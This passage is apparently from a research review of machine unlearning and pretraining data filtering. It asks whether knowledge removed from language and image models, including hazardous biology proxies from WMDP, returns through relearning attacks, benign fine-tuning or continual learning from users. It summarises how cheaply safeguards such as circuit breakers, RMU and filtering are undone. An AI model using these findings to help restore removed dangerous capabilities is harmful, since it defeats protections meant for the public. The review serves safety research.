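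The evidence about layers is less conclusive. Xiang and colleagues warn that similar internal activity does not prove that a model is retrieving the same facts. In another of their analyses, the activity for Chinese questions differed clearly before and after unlearning as early as the tenth layer.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in terms of the directions along which a model's internal activity varies. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant directions, and relearning can easily reverse those changes.

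In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest survey of unlearned models, examining 398 publicly released models produced by eight unlearning methods. The models had learned about fictitious authors and then unlearned some of them. The team asked questions that pointed to an unlearned author without giving the name. When a model did not produce the name, the team used the activity in its middle and later layers to estimate which words that activity was leading towards. If any part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates, the team counted the author as still accessible.

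They put the results on a scale from 0, the level of a model that had never learned about the authors, to 1, the level before unlearning:

score = (A(unlearned) − A(never taught)) / (A(original) − A(never taught))

Here A is the share of these questions on which the author was still accessible. The median A was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the never-taught level. One method that trains models to reply "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, so the typical model trained with it had the name as readily available inside it as before.

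Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to reject the target answers, did much better. Its median score was 0.00, and 46% of its models scored above the never-taught level. Perfect erasure would give a similar figure, since about half the models would score slightly above that level by chance. However, 26% of the NPO models exceeded it by a statistically significant margin, so the method worked unevenly.

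Song and colleagues then retrained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores recovered forgotten facts faster, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. A developer could therefore use such an audit to choose the safer of two unlearned models, but not to certify that a particular laboratory protocol had been erased.

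The audit also stopped working once it became a training target. When the team trained models to score lower on it, the scores fell, but the models recovered more of the knowledge after retraining. The training had hidden the knowledge from the audit. A low score is therefore much better evidence of erasure if the developer has not trained the model to get one.

Recovery does not always mean that unlearning has failed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes unlearning methods that reduced accuracy on the forgotten data to 0% but left it fully restorable. However, models retrained without that data also showed high rates of restoration, because they had kept general features from their earlier pretraining. A recovery test therefore needs a reference model that never had the relevant knowledge, even from pretraining.

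### Methods that claim to erase

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to remove the knowledge that ordinary unlearning leaves behind. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that unlearning must also change the minor directions of a model's activity. *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) reports that properties of the weights predict how well unlearned image classifiers resist relearning, so its method acts on the weights rather than only on the outputs.

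Lee and colleagues have the strongest evidence of something close to erasure. In their Korean experiment, they also trained a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model, a technique called distillation. This network ended up with the same outputs as the formerly bilingual model, but it later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. It had learned the behaviour the team wanted but had no old weights in which Korean could remain.

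A developer who wants to remove knowledge does not have a perfect example to imitate, so the team next used ordinary unlearned models as the teachers. The new networks still resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never been trained on the material. The results were weaker when the original unlearning had damaged skills the team wanted to keep.

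Training a new network from scratch is expensive. The team's cheaper method, UNDO, partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise

The developer sets the amount of damage with α, which runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (complete replacement), while β sets the strength of the noise. More damage makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn, but the repair takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method took 60 to 80% of the computing power and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues showed this for small models on the language and arithmetic tasks. UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP, a more realistic benchmark of questions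 related to weapons of mass destruction.

UNDO would take too much compute to repeat every few hours on a model that updates as often as Cursor's. A developer could more plausibly use it once, before release. That may be enough if UNDO leaves no hidden knowledge for later training to uncover, but the model could still learn the subject from new material, as the English-only model learned Korean.

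A model may also be able to infer an erased fact from others it still knows. For example, if a developer deletes the fact that a certain engineer lives in Lyon, the model can still give the answer if it knows where she works and that everyone at that office lives in Lyon. Deeb and Roger's test does not cover this problem, because its facts were chosen so that a model cannot infer one from another.

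*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes removing some of the supporting facts as well. The method searches the model's answers and internal activity for chains of facts that lead back to the target, and combines them into a network. It then calculates a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. The paper reports that this method produces much deeper forgetting than methods that target single facts, and that it preserves the model's general usefulness. However, the supporting facts may be harmless in themselves, and a system that keeps learning could relearn them from ordinary documents.

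## Does ordinary further training bring removed knowledge back?

Knowledge that survives unlearning matters only if something brings it back. Deeb and Roger retrained their model on other facts it had unlearned, which a released system would rarely encounter by chance. A system that keeps learning is mostly trained on ordinary material, such as customers' documents and questions on related subjects. Experiments on language models, image models and databases of facts have found that training on harmless material can restore removed knowledge, sometimes within a few dozen updates. How much returns depends heavily on the unlearning method and the training material.

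### Harmless text on a related subject

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) coined the term "benign relearning" in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* They trained unlearned models on text that did not contain the removed answers, then tested them again on the removed knowledge. They present this as an attack in which someone deliberately chooses the text, but a system could encounter similar text in ordinary use.

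In one test, a model wrote answers to 70 questions from WMDP, a benchmark related to weapons of mass destruction, and a second AI model scored them from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, lowered the average to 1.67. Further training on general public information about related subjects raised it to 5.2, restoring about 83% of the lost points. Two other unlearning methods lowered the score to about 1, and further training again raised it above 5. The scores reflect the second model's judgment of the answers' quality and do not show that anyone could use the answers in a laboratory.

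Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model would recover a single name. They made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then trained it on passages without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model again answered "Hermione Granger". In this test and a similar one on the book titles of fictitious authors, the missing words returned in over 70% of cases if the unlearning had been light. More thorough unlearning made them harder to recover. In the book-title test, recovery declined when training continued past about 40 steps.

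A smaller experiment shows how training on one piece of text can restore another that was unlearned. The team had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", and then unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 training steps, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without removing the association between them.

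How often the pair came back also depended heavily on the training text. English lists ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, lists of women's names 20% of the time, and gibberish 9% of the time. Unselected training text would contain much more material like the women's names and gibberish than like the lists ending in "Anthony".

### Shared subject or shared form

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of relatedness more systematically in BLUR, a benchmark for unlearning. They prepared three kinds of training text for each removed subject, none of which contained the answers. For Harry Potter, the most related text described the character, the less related text was about wizards and magic in general, and the unrelated text was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin placeholder.

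The score, ROUGE-L recall, is the length of the longest sequence of words that the new answer shares with the original model's answer, divided by the length of the original answer. A score of 1 would mean the whole original answer returned. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

| Removed subject | After unlearning | After most related text | After less related text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
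| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Hazardous science (WMDP) | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| 200 famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that more closely related text restores more of the removed knowledge. They also write that every kind of training raised the score, but their figures show that filler text lowered it for the famous people under all three unlearning methods they tested. For that subject, the less related text, about popular car brands, restored almost as much as text about films and celebrities. After NPO unlearning, it restored slightly more.

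ROUGE-L also rises when a model starts writing proper sentences again. After gradient ascent, the WMDP model produced text to which the original model assigned extremely low probability, so some of its recovery may have been in grammar and phrasing. Such improvements are less likely to explain the car-brand result with NPO, because that model's answers were still about as predictable as the original's.

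Phrasing is central to a different explanation. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that removed knowledge returns mainly when the new text has the same sentence structure as the old, whatever its subject. They worked with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. Their test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. They then trained copies of the model on one of two sets:

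- The same-subject set asked other things about the removed authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won.
- The same-form set asked for full names, in nearly the same words as the test questions, but about different authors.

The team measured likeness of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer sentence)

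The same-form set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the same-subject set scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning, the same-form set restored names within a few updates, while the same-subject set restored none, even though it often contained them. The same-form set also consistently restored more than the same-subject set with the other two unlearning methods.

Yoon and colleagues also gave both sets to a model that had never learned about the ten authors. It produced none of the names during 47 steps of training. The unlearned model therefore recovered the names from what unlearning had left in its weights rather than inferring them from the new text.

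According to the team, unlearning had suppressed the wrong words. During unlearning, the model's loss grew faster on standard phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", than on the names themselves. Training on other authors' names made the phrases likely again, and the removed names returned with them. When the team reworded the unlearning examples in many ways, the model forgot the names faster, and after 50 steps of unlearning none of them came back. The model also lost less of its other knowledge.

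Yoon and colleagues repeated the BLUR experiments because the original comparison had given some training texts more updates than others. They gave each text the same number of updates and recorded the best score reached during training. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and even Lorem Ipsum restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as the other texts did. Taking the best of several fluctuating scores favours noisy results. But the peak still matters for safety, because a company that released every checkpoint would eventually release the one that had regained the most removed knowledge.

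Shared form probably isn't the whole explanation. The same-form set gave the model practice at naming authors, not only at a sentence structure. The differences in form among the BLUR texts were small, at 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 for WMDP. And the removed authors' names all followed one pattern, whereas dangerous knowledge is spread over many kinds of textbooks, papers and protocols. Still, the result weakens the case for screening a learning stream by subject. As the team points out, a company could reject fine-tuning data about a removed person, but could hardly reject every question with similar wording.

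### Image models

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found the same problem, which they call concept resurgence, in models that generate images from text. Developers use unlearning to remove real people, copyrighted characters or violent images from these models, and often fine-tune the models afterwards to add something new.

The researchers applied seven unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. In one test they removed 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities chosen at random. In another they removed cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other objects. They used automatic classifiers to measure how often the model still produced the removed content. The table gives the percentages before and after fine-tuning.

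| Unlearning method | Celebrities | Objects | Violent, hateful and similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | not tested |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
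| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Some of the high final figures come from cases where the method had removed little to begin with, such as SalUn on objects. EraseDiff gives clearer evidence that removed knowledge returns, because it removed the celebrities and objects almost completely and ordinary fine-tuning brought most of them back. A single fictional character, Iron Man, returned less often, in at most 37% of the test images.

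UCE is the main exception. Most of the other methods train the model away from a concept step by step. UCE instead directly calculates a change to the weights that connect words with images, so that a celebrity's name leads to something more general, such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence when they fine-tuned a UCE model with LoRA, which adds a small set of extra weights, and only a little when they fine-tuned all the weights. UCE works best on concepts tied to particular words. It removed violent and hateful images poorly even before fine-tuning, so its stability on those concepts matters little.

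After MACE removed ten celebrities from a model, just 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 examples were enough to bring back some of the removed knowledge. Fine-tuned models also sometimes produced removed content that nobody had asked for. One put a car into a picture of an aeroplane, which a developer who tested only requests for cars would have missed.

### When later deletions undo earlier ones

A developer may have to remove knowledge from a model repeatedly, for example because people ask at different times for their data to be deleted. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether later removals disturb earlier ones. They removed five classes of image, one after another, from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions.

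For each class, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on that class, recorded how the weights changed, and reversed that change. When they combined the deletions by simple averaging, accuracy on the first class fell from the original model's 64% to 0% and stayed there through the third deletion. It rose to 4% after the fourth deletion and 16% after the fifth. Accuracy on the fourth class also recovered slightly, from 2% to 8%.

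Lin and colleagues attribute this to conflict between deletions, because one may require raising a weight that another requires lowering. Their method, CATA, finds the dominant direction of change for each weight and discards changes in the opposite direction. With CATA, no class recovered in the same model, but one class still rose from 0% to 8% in a larger version of CLIP.

Averaging may also have weakened the first deletion simply by shrinking its share of the combined change from all of it to a fifth. The method also recalculates the combined change from the original weights each time, so the result is about combining deletions and does not show that a model recovers a class while learning something new.

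The paper's most dramatic figure is weaker evidence that removed knowledge returned. Under a method called LIP, accuracy on the first class rose from 0% to 74%, but accuracy on the classes the model was meant to keep had fallen below 1%, so the model may have been giving the same answer to almost every picture. With sequential gradient ascent, accuracy on the first class stayed at or near 0%, though accuracy on the other classes fell from 59% to 44%.

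### Why learning one text changes another answer

Because facts share weights, training on a harmless text x also changes how likely the model is to give a removed answer a. The gradient of log p(x) lists, for each weight, how much a small increase would raise the log-probability of x, and each update moves the weights by the learning rate η times this gradient. To first order, meaning for updates small enough that curvature does not matter, the removed answer changes by:

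Δ log p(a) ≈ η · [∇ log p(a) · ∇ log p(x)]

The product in brackets is the overlap of the two gradients, found by multiplying their entries for each weight and adding the results. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (2, 1) for a and (3, −1) for x would overlap by 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. With a learning rate of 0.001, training on x would raise the log-probability of a by 0.005. If the overlap were negative, the same update would make the removed answer less likely.

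Yoon and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In their unlearned models, the gradients of the same-form questions were much closer in direction to the gradients of the removed names than the gradients of the same-subject questions were.

Small changes can matter if they add up over many updates. Suppose a model gives a removed answer with 5% probability. Its log-odds are ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94 nats. If each of 10,000 updates adds an average of 0.0002 nats to the log-odds, they rise by 2 nats to −0.94, which is a probability of about 28%.

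Now suppose the updates push the answer up and down at random, with no average effect. If single updates vary by 0.002 nats and are independent, the typical total drift after 10,000 updates is 0.002 × √10,000, or 0.2 nats. An upward drift of that size would raise the answer from 5% to about 6%. Gradual return therefore depends on a consistent push, not just on many updates.

A consistent push can be hard to notice early on. In this example it is ten times smaller than the variation between single updates, and its total effect matches that of the variation only after 100 updates. A test of 47 updates, like Yoon's, could not reliably detect it. The answer's probability also rises faster over time, from 5% to 12.5% in the first 5,000 updates and then to 28% in the next 5,000.

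The effects in the experiments above were much stronger than in the example. An answer that went from 1% to 50% in 47 updates would have gained about 0.1 nats per update, 500 times the push in the example. Extrapolating such a rate over months would be unreliable, because the overlap changes as the weights do, and the push from x weakens as the model learns x and the loss on x flattens out.

Suriyakumar and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified, linear image model from which a concept has been perfectly erased:

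size of the gradient within the erased concept's directions ≥ 2 · √(1 − αₜ) · √γ

Here γ measures the overlap between the new training directions and the erased concept's directions, and 1 − αₜ is the share of noise in the image at a given stage of generation. If γ is above zero, new training must change the weights in the erased directions. Even a small gradient can cause a large change where the loss is fairly flat. The proof does not extend to real image models, which are not linear. Bounding the size of a change also does not prove that the change rebuilds the same picture.

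### Return as a side effect of repair

There is reason to expect ordinary training to make removed answers more likely, at least at first, because it repairs things that the model should have kept but unlearning damaged. Mixed use would do little harm if ordinary text made a removed answer less likely as often as it made it more likely.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) explains how removed knowledge can return in models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Lyon is in France". The model represents each entity, such as Lyon, by a row of numbers, and every fact about Lyon uses the same row. To remove one of those facts, an unlearning method changes Lyon's row, which also makes the model worse at the true facts about Lyon. Further training on true facts moves the row back, so the model rates the removed fact as more plausible again.

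Fazel and colleagues compare each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the removed facts, and give both the same further training. This comparison is necessary because facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even the retrained model partly works out the missing ones. The measure of return, which they call leakage, is:

leakage = (rise in the unlearned model) − (rise in the retrained model)

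Leakage is how much more the score for the removed facts rises in the unlearned model than in the retrained one during further training. The score measures how highly a model ranks those facts. If it rose by 0.10 in the unlearned model and by 0.04 in the retrained one, leakage would be 0.06. Two recent unlearning methods leaked on every graph and type of model that the team tested. In one case, the unlearned model ranked the removed facts nearly as low as the retrained model did at release, but after ordinary further training, leakage was about as large as the drop in score that unlearning had caused.

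The team also derived a formula that predicts how the rows will move:

change in the rows = −Φᵀ (K + σI)⁻¹ r

The vector r measures how much unlearning has worsened the model's score on each fact in the new training data. Φ contains those facts' gradients, and K contains the overlaps between them. The number σ represents how short or incomplete the training is, and I is the identity matrix. If unlearning has damaged nothing in the new training data, r is zero and the formula predicts no movement. It also predicts no movement once training has repaired the damage, so the return of removed knowledge through this route should level off.

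Fazel and colleagues used the formula to design an unlearning method that accounts for the later repair. It reduced leakage by 46 to 63% on one graph and by 50 to 82% on another, compared with the strongest existing method for knowledge graphs. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats the gradients as fixed and leaves out how Adam, a common training procedure, scales the step for each weight. It is practical mainly because a fact in a knowledge-graph model depends on only three rows, whereas a fact in a language model depends on a great many weights.

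*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) develops a comparable theory for language models, but it covers trained behaviour, such as giving safe answers, rather than removed facts. Its formula also uses a table of gradient overlaps. It splits the effect of further training into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which tends to undo the earlier training. The theory predicts a stronger rebound when the earlier training used a narrow range of examples.

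If removed facts behaved the same way, unlearning with varied examples should last longer, as Yoon's team found. The theory also predicts that a model will relearn a lost behaviour faster than it first learned it. Repeating an unlearning procedure might therefore be quicker the second time, although this would need to be tested on removed knowledge. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern of gradient overlaps stays fairly stable during training. The evidence for that comes from limited periods of fine-tuning, so the theory gives little guidance about months of updates.

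The repair account fits several of the other results. For example, unlearning with Yoon's reworded examples did less damage to a model's other knowledge and lasted longer. However, Hu and colleagues found that heavier unlearning, which would normally cause more damage, was harder to reverse, so damage alone does not determine how much knowledge returns.

### From short runs to months of use

A developer could reasonably object that these experiments barely resemble real use. Researchers typically remove some knowledge from a model, train it once on a small, uniform set of material, and test it. Yoon's main runs lasted at most 47 updates, and the repeated BLUR runs lasted between 4 and 30. A released system would train on a changing mixture of subjects and formats over months, and many of the resulting changes to the model might cancel out. The decline Hu's team saw after about 40 steps also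 suggests that a removed answer can return and then fade again.

This reply is a good reason not to treat the highest recovery figures as forecasts. It doesn't show that removal lasts, because short experiments would also miss a slow, consistent trend toward recovery. The training data in real use may not be very mixed either. A service that trains a model on one company's documents will give it thousands of reports, tickets and forms in the same few formats, and Yoon's team found the most recovery under that condition.

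Evidence from longer sequences is still limited. Lin's team extended its series of deletions, and with CATA most of the removed classes stayed near 0%, but the series included no ordinary learning between deletions. Fazel's experiments are closer to continued use because they mix old facts with new ones and compare the result with a properly retrained model, but they follow a deletion through only one period of further training. Suriyakumar and colleagues call for research on long series of updates that alternate learning and unlearning.

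The type of training also matters. All of these experiments trained models on prepared text, images or facts. In reward-based training such as Cursor's, a model that almost never produces a removed answer would rarely earn a reward for it. The answer could still return through overlap with other suggestions that are rewarded. The strength of that overlap in a reward-trained model is still unknown, and experiments on prepared text do not measure it.

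## Does knowledge left out of the training data stay out?

A model that never read about a subject can still learn it later, and a released system that keeps learning may have months to do so. The protection that filtering gives therefore depends on how much text the model would need to learn the subject. Researchers report figures ranging from about 100,000 tokens to more than 300 million.

### The Deep Ignorance models

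The highest figure comes from *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructional and specialist text. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions of it, so a gap between them on biology questions should come from the filter.

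The filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search, using terms that a language model picked out of 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, stay in the training data. The rest go to a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell threat-related text from ordinary biology and everything else. A page on kitchen hygiene might contain two of the terms, but this second stage should keep it in the training data. The second stage used under 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

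The team tested a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models for "proxy knowledge", meaning facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. They took their questions from the biology part of WMDP, where always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options side by side, but measured the probability it gave each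 answer separately, adjusted for length. The models trained on filtered data scored at about chance on this second test and matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

### Training the filtered models further

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that a developer adds to a finished model by training small sets of extra weights at several layers. The developer trains these weights to leave the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On harmful text, the weights are trained to turn that activity at right angles to its original direction, so that later layers can no longer use it. Before any further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering.

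The team tested both safeguards by fine-tuning the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change. In other experiments, the same kind of test brought back unlearned knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the threat-related documents, going through the full set twice. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good text to be harder to obtain than computing power, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

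Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo data filtering costs under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. They treat 305 million tokens as roughly the amount of training needed to recover the knowledge, whereas O'Brien's team presents it as an amount that the models withstood. If a system learns from its users, a person who wants the knowledge back largely doesn't have to provide the computing power or text, because the company pays for the training and other users supply text.

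To test whether the models could use information that was in front of them, the team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking held up better here, since models treated with it tended to fail even with the answer on the page. Combining the two gave broader protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. (Adding false documents to the training data gave no clear further benefit.)

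These results may not generalize. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that the missing information alone explains the filtered models' resistance. The models were also weak for their size, because the team trained them only until they passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions.

Evidence from a stronger model is harder to interpret. OpenAI reduced the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, whose weights it has published. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction, but found its biology performance "not off trend". The paper suggests that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The result may equally mean that a partial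 reduction removes little of what a capable model would have learned.

### Studies in which filtered knowledge returned sooner

Most other researchers use a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, kept medicine out of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When only the words and phrases were removed, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened its medical predictions much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

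Fine-tuning on medical papers nevertheless brought every model back to the unfiltered level. At the largest size, undoing the finer filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the subject. Undoing document filtering, the method O'Brien's team used, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found even less resistance. They removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of all training tokens, and then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. A model with about a billion weights needed only 0.10 million tokens, less than an ordinary book, to predict new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The amount rose to 2.09 million tokens when, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that trained the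 model to treat text from some of the removed documents as less likely. They call both amounts small.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 92 million tokens of text on the removed subject to match a model trained on unfiltered data, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. A model trained with the paper's main method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to certain weights during training, also needed 92 million.

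In some cases, Lee and colleagues' distilled networks relearned the skill almost as slowly as filtered models. But Lee and colleagues retrained them for only 500 steps, while O'Brien's test ran for 10,000. They judged each model at the learning rate that recovered the skill fastest.

Much of the difference between 0.10 million and 305 million tokens probably comes from the studies measuring different things. O'Brien's team asked models about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and a model can improve at that by picking up the vocabulary and style of research papers without learning much medicine. The studies also used different models and covered different subjects, so the two figures don't estimate the same quantity.

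Another part of the explanation is that a model learns something about a missing subject from the rest of its training data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which neither player is ever in check. When they gave these models the first check of a new game, the legal reply the models ranked highest was the move actually played in 65 to 68% of games. For models trained on all games, the figure was 68 to 71%.

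In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left the checks in the chess games but gave the models no training on how to reply to them. The models put about half of their probability on moves that ignored the check. Once that training was restored, they needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needs to learn the skill, or up to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. An artificial rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one, so the models had a head start on the real skill in particular. The head start grew as the models improved at chess in general.

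Marosi and Antal also ran the experiment that most resembles learning from a live stream of text. They filtered nearly all text on the programming language Rust out of the training data of a model with 7 billion weights, and later trained the model on ordinary, unfiltered text. Before this later training, 17.6% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled. After 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, 37.4% did, compared with 41.1% for a model trained without the filter from the start. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that making up the delay takes less training as models get better.

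Rust is relatively easy to relearn because it shares so much with other programming languages. Related knowledge is no such help in relearning an arbitrary fact, such as the date of an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works best on precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, and poorly on tendencies such as toxic language.

It is unclear whether filtering will be more or less durable in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training text to recover, while Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed about the same number of tokens at every size. Maiwald and colleagues found that, in models of protein sequences, both the effect of filtering and the effort needed to undo it rose with size. Even so, a modest amount of further training on the removed data restored most of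 what their largest models had lost.

### Could ordinary use supply enough text?

Suppose a popular assistant trains on the text of its users' conversations and documents, and that this comes to 10 billion tokens a day. (Cursor's Tab model would reach that volume if each of its 400 million daily requests contributed 25 tokens.) Suppose also that 0.1% of the text concerns the filtered subject. If T is the number of tokens on the subject that a study used, N is the number of tokens a day and s is the subject's share, then

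days = T / (N · s) = 305 million / (10 billion × 0.001) ≈ 30

The assistant would take about a month to match the full amount in O'Brien's test. The table repeats the calculation for other studies and for a share of 0.001%, the share left if a filter on the stream caught 99% of the relevant text.

| Study | Tokens on the subject | State of the model by then | Time at 0.1% | Time at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
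| O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million | Still resisting | 30 days | 8.4 years |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 92 million | Back to the unfiltered level | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with negative examples | 2.09 million | Predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model | 5 hours | 21 days |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 0.10 million | Predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model | 14 minutes | 1 day |

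The total volume of text matters as much as the share that is relevant. A model that learns from one company's documents might take in 10 million tokens a day. If 0.1% of those were relevant, it would take over 80 years to reach 305 million relevant tokens.

These times are not forecasts, because the model in O'Brien's test trained only on the forbidden subject, whereas here it would train on 999 tokens about other things for each relevant one. Training on those other tokens also changes the weights and may overwrite what the model has just learned. The Rust experiment suggests that such dilution does not prevent learning, at least when the model has a head start, but nobody has measured how much it slows the learning of isolated facts.

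The learning rate could also be very different from the 0.00002 that O'Brien's team used. A company that updates its product every day has good reason to use a lower rate, since large updates cause more forgetting. To first order, a tenth of the learning rate moves the weights a tenth as far for the same text, so 30 days would become about 300. Researchers who simulate attacks do the opposite. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, chose the learning rate that undid each model's safeguard soonest.

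O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 305 million tokens, before the models' resistance failed. The breaking point could be slightly higher or many times higher. A live system might need fewer tokens, because the team used the same documents twice and fresh text might teach more per token. But it might also need more, because those documents were scientific, and most of what users type about a subject is questions, which contain fewer facts than papers do.

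The calculation shows that volume alone would not rule out relearning in a very large product. It also assumes that the company trains on the text itself, whereas Cursor trains mainly on users' reactions.

### Whether live updates store usable facts

All of this assumes that small updates during use can put knowledge into the weights that the model can use later. Saka reported in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (October 2026) that a simple version of this idea mostly fails. The model read a long document in short pieces and, after each piece, made one small update to some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Over a book, this lowered the loss of conventionally designed models by 5 to 8%.

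The improvement did not come from remembering the content. Saka asked questions about long documents while showing the model only about the last 2,000 tokens. On one test, a model with 27 billion weights scored 87% when it could see the whole document and 40% when it could see only the end. After its weights were updated on the whole document, it scored 38% when it could see only the end. Seven other tests gave the same result. Saka thinks the updates adjust the model to a document's vocabulary and style. This is also a reason to doubt that Glarou and Jaggi's models had learned much medicine after 100,000 tokens.

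Saka then tried to write facts into the weights by training the model on each statement 20 times. In one test with 100 facts, the 27-billion-weight model could complete every statement word for word. It answered 78% of reworded questions correctly when they had the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text, but only 30% when they were in chat format. It scored 80% in chat format when the prompt included the fact. The training had mainly taught the model to continue a certain pattern of text.

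Learning 30 facts in this way also lowered a smaller model's score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of that drop came from the model leaving out the marker that should introduce its final answer, but its score under more lenient scoring still fell from 86% to 72%. With a fifth of the learning rate, the model stored less than half as many facts, and its mathematics score fell nearly as much.

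A company would not release an assistant that lost its arithmetic whenever it learned something, so this weakness helps to keep filtered subjects out for now, but it may not last. Saka deliberately used a minimal method on models that had not been trained to learn this way. Other researchers report that models retrieve more after tens of billions of tokens of training in using their own updates. Saka also taught each fact by repeating a single statement, while O'Neill's experiments found that varied examples worked far better.

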